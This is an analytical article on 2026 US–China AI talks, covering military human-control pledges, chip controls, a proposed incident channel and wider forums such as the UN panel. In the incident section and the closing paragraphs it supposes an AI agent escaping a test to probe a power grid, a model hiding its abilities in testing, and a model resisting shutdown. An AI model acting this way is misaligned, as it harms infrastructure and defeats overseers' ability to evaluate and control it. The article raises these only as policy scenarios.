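The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But in Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the leaders' next meeting, only Trump uses that term, while Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence". Safety researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the dialogue's name is not evidence that either government shares the researchers' fears about such systems.

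#### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent described what he expected from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The table compares his expectations with what emerged in the two days after the meeting on 19 November.

| Expected | Public result by 21 November |
|---|---|
| Progress in the new dialogue | A general plan for relations, but no reported separate AI session |
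| An exchange of methods for testing models before release | No reported exchange |
| Human judgement "firmly in command" | Xi called for AI to stay under human control; Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions |
| A direct channel for serious incidents | Already agreed in September; no published rules for using it |

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place separately or the leaders' conversation replaced it. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the notice for an online discussion on 23 November, treats both the dialogue and the channel as still being developed.

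The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's account. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. The two accounts are compatible, but a Chinese official could later deny that China promised anything about weapons.

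Even if both leaders made the promise, much would depend on what "major" and "involve" meant. An officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in each decision but might not prevent mistakes.

Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed controls that would stifle AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "robust regulation", but Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says he rejected "globalist" regulation. Rejecting "robust" regulation would cover strict American laws as well as international ones, while rejecting "globalist" regulation would leave more room for rules that each country writes for itself. He did not reject all safeguards under either version, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace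 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports him saying that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good.

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way summit the same day. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI. It lists nuclear risks, energy and UN reform among the subjects of the joint declaration, but not AI, so Russia had no reported part in the AI talks.

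### What the two sides could agree on

Misuse by non-state actors was the easiest subject, as it had been for the scientists who signed the London statement. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers at a Fudan University centre argue that Bessent's emphasis on this threat moved the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a danger that both sides could accept as shared. A Chinese official who sees such misuse as a danger to social stability and an American official who sees it as a catastrophic risk can support the same safeguards.

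The two countries could reach a more specific agreement on biological weapons. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that they might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA would check whether an order matched a dangerous organism. Screening would make an attack harder even if an AI model had already given the attacker instructions, and neither country would have to reveal how its models work.

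Human control over nuclear weapons was also relatively easy to accept, since neither leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. Extending the promise to other weapons is harder, because an air defence system may have seconds to respond to a missile, and a country that waits for human approval could lose an advantage. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear weapons are probably the only case in which both countries would give up the benefits of AI. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries went further in Shenzhen than McGuire expected, at least in words.

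Of the subjects left out of the talks, content rules, privacy and the effects of AI on jobs are mostly domestic matters. Neither China nor the US wants the other involved in its rules on speech and censorship. Another ChinaFile contributor compares AI governance to a pyramid, with extreme risks at the tip, questions such as privacy and copyright in the middle, and AI's effects on society at the base. The US–China dialogue understandably concentrates on the tip, but many European lawyers and Chinese social scientists work on the other two levels.

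Chip export controls stayed out for a different reason. Both governments care a great deal about them but want opposite things. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily checked test of each side's sincerity, while McGuire wants to exclude them from any safety dialogue.

The dispute is also more complicated than the US refusing to sell chips that China wants. Around the time of the May summit, the US reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The H200 is a powerful but second-tier AI chip from Nvidia. No H200s had arrived under this arrangement by late May. The Fudan researchers cite China's objections to American conditions, including sending the chips through the US for testing, and Lee adds that some Chinese officials feared deeper dependence. In November, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen,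 the US moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### What would count as an AI incident?

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the year's talks, but its purpose is still vague. Berkowitz notes that neither side has explained which incidents would justify an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, there was no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

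Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and starts probing the computers that run a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could mistake it for a military attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned of this kind of error before the May summit, according to Concordia AI's newsletter. The American side could quickly send a message explaining the malfunction and listing the internet addresses that China should block.

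Chinese officials would have reason to doubt the message, because a government carrying out a real attack could send the same one. They would want technical details they could check, but those details might reveal how capable the model was and how to exploit it. The company would also have to tell the American government about the escape before the government could warn anyone.

The next difficulty is deciding which events qualify. Neither government has published criteria, so the answers in the table are inferences from how each side usually frames AI risk.

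| Invented event | American official | Chinese official |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped agent attacks the other country's power grid | Incident | Incident |
| Terrorists use a model to design a dangerous virus | Incident | Incident |
| Criminals use an open Chinese model to hack American hospitals | Incident involving a Chinese model | Perhaps an ordinary crime, since the developer no longer controls the model |
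| A fake video causes a run on a Chinese bank | Probably fraud | Probably an incident, because it threatens social stability |
| A model hides its abilities in a test but harms nobody | Perhaps a serious warning sign | Perhaps a serious warning sign |

The last event shows why a shared definition would not be enough. Researchers in both countries already test for such deception, so officials on both sides could consider it serious. But they would still hesitate to report it, because an alert would give a competitor information about an unreleased model.

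The definition would be harder to agree on with more participants. A European official might want it to cover a hiring system that illegally rejects women, as the EU AI Act does. A Russian official might want to add foreign influence campaigns, even those in which the AI worked as its users intended. If an emergency line carried all these reports, it would soon stop being useful in emergencies.

The two governments could avoid much of this argument if they defined incidents by their effects. For example, they could require an alert when an event involving AI crosses a border and could look like a deliberate attack, or when it threatens mass deaths. The first two events in the table would qualify, the hospital attack might, and the other two normally would not. Xiao suggests that the countries discuss their terminology and hold joint or parallel exercises, which would let them test such a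 rule before they needed it.

### The wider forums

Most governments take no part in the US–China talks. They discuss AI in other forums, where the concerns included in the agreed text depend largely on who the members are.

| Forum | Concerns that shape the text | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Developing countries' access to AI, alongside safety and human rights | Voted for the panel's members |
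| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Development, sovereignty and controllability | Shares the emphasis on sovereignty, but the project is Chinese |
| BRICS statement of July 2025 | Digital sovereignty, development and a central role for the UN | Full member |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Outside since its expulsion from the Council in 2022 |

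The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a meeting for governments and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are limited to civilian AI, so neither covers the main military subject of the US–China talks.

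In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, and only the US and Paraguay voted against. The US objected that the panel exceeded the UN's role. The vote shows broad support for a UN process, though approving a list of experts commits a government to very little.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely base. China's accompanying action plan called for helping developing countries, respecting national sovereignty and keeping AI "controllable". The plan appeals to governments that want technology without outside supervision of their laws. Russia shares that aim, but an organisation centred on China could deepen Russia's reliance on Chinese models.

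Russia has more influence in BRICS. In December 2024, Putin announced a network to link Russian AI companies and researchers with those of other BRICS countries. The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement in Rio de Janeiro also reflected the concerns of Brazil, which chaired the summit, and of other large developing countries. The statement is not legally binding.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The UK, the EU and the US under Biden signed it. The convention binds countries that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. China took no part in the negotiations. European concerns therefore produced the strongest legal form of the four, but two of the communities compared here are outside the convention.

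Ramich and colleagues, who work in Moscow, find a similar division in technical and economic bodies. They describe the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, as the place where the US and the EU combine their approaches. China prefers the UN's International Telecommunication Union, where governments lead. But it is doubtful that the US and the EU still form one "liberal" camp. By the researchers' own count, "human rights" appears nine times in the American documents from 2022 and not at all in those from 2025, while "safety" falls from 25 mentions to one, though the documents from the two years also differ in type.

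### Narrow or broad cooperation?

Advocates of narrow talks want governments to concentrate on a few catastrophic risks. McGuire combines such talks with "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argues that China uses safety talks mainly to seek access to American technology. In his account of the Geneva meeting, the US sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He estimates that China is eight months behind in AI and that tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries.

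McGuire has inside knowledge of the 2024 talks, though he was also responsible for American policy at the time. His argument is weak on verification. He says any agreement with China would now be impossible to verify, but expects an American lead would let the US detect cheating. He does not explain how better models would reveal a secret training run or a hidden data centre.

Pressure could also have the opposite effect. The Fudan researchers report that domestic suppliers provided more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and they expect China to avoid relying on supplies that Washington can cut off. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls escalating to de-escalate a "dead end", because each control invites retaliation. The events of November support only part of McGuire's case. Xi still endorsed cooperation on AI safety after the new chip restrictions,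 so pressure and talks can coexist. But China did not publicly accept any limit on its development.

Some Chinese scholars also favour a narrow agenda, but without the pressure. Xiao considers a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and recommends work on specific shared risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University agrees that the scope should be limited, but insists that governance must include poorer countries and not become a closed club.

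One reason for a broader agenda is that governments, unlike most other groups, tend to put help with developing and using AI before safety. A country without advanced models may see little benefit in a treaty that protects the position of the leading countries, but those countries need its cooperation. For example, if DNA companies in 30 countries screen their orders and those in one other country do not, a terrorist can order from that country.

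Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and, in return, gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In a comparable AI agreement, countries might adopt safeguards against misuse in return for computing power, training and a voice in setting standards. Critics could object that negotiations on development and sovereignty would take years, while AI capabilities change within months. Sharing computing power would also conflict with a policy of restricting it.

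Governments could handle urgent US–China matters in the bilateral talks and development at the UN. Other countries might then see the bilateral talks as the closed club that Cai warns about. China already uses this argument against the US. On 16 November, its foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles when asked about an American AI supply agreement with nine countries, China News Service reported. The same criticism could apply to a safety agreement that China and the US negotiated alone.

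### Is rivalry the main obstacle?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argues in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition. On this view, better understanding between research communities would help only a little, because the two governments already recognise many of the same dangers.

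Harms that both sides fear provide a test of the argument. If different views of risk were the main obstacle, the US and China should agree readily on loss of control, which worries scientists in both countries and which Xi has mentioned. If the main obstacle were rivalry, they should accept general principles but avoid any measure that would slow their own companies or expose their secrets. The 2026 talks fit the rivalry explanation better. Both leaders endorsed human control or guardrails, but neither accepted inspections, a public limit on training, or a duty to report dangerous test results.

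Rivalry explains less about disagreements in the wider forums. The US and its European allies voted differently on the UN panel and disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. China and Russia are close partners, but China puts more emphasis on testing models and Russia on who builds them. Different priorities and ideas about the state's role matter more in these cases.

Rivalry can also shape a government's view of risk. An American official who fears falling behind China has a reason to doubt warnings that would justify a slowdown, and a Chinese official who fears American controls may suspect that such warnings are a trick. This makes it hard to separate rivalry completely from disagreement about risk when explaining why governments fail to agree. Proposing that the two governments warn each other when a model resists shutdown during a test would be a useful experiment. Scientists in both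 countries already study this behaviour, so if the governments still refused, the reason would probably not be that they disagree about what is dangerous.
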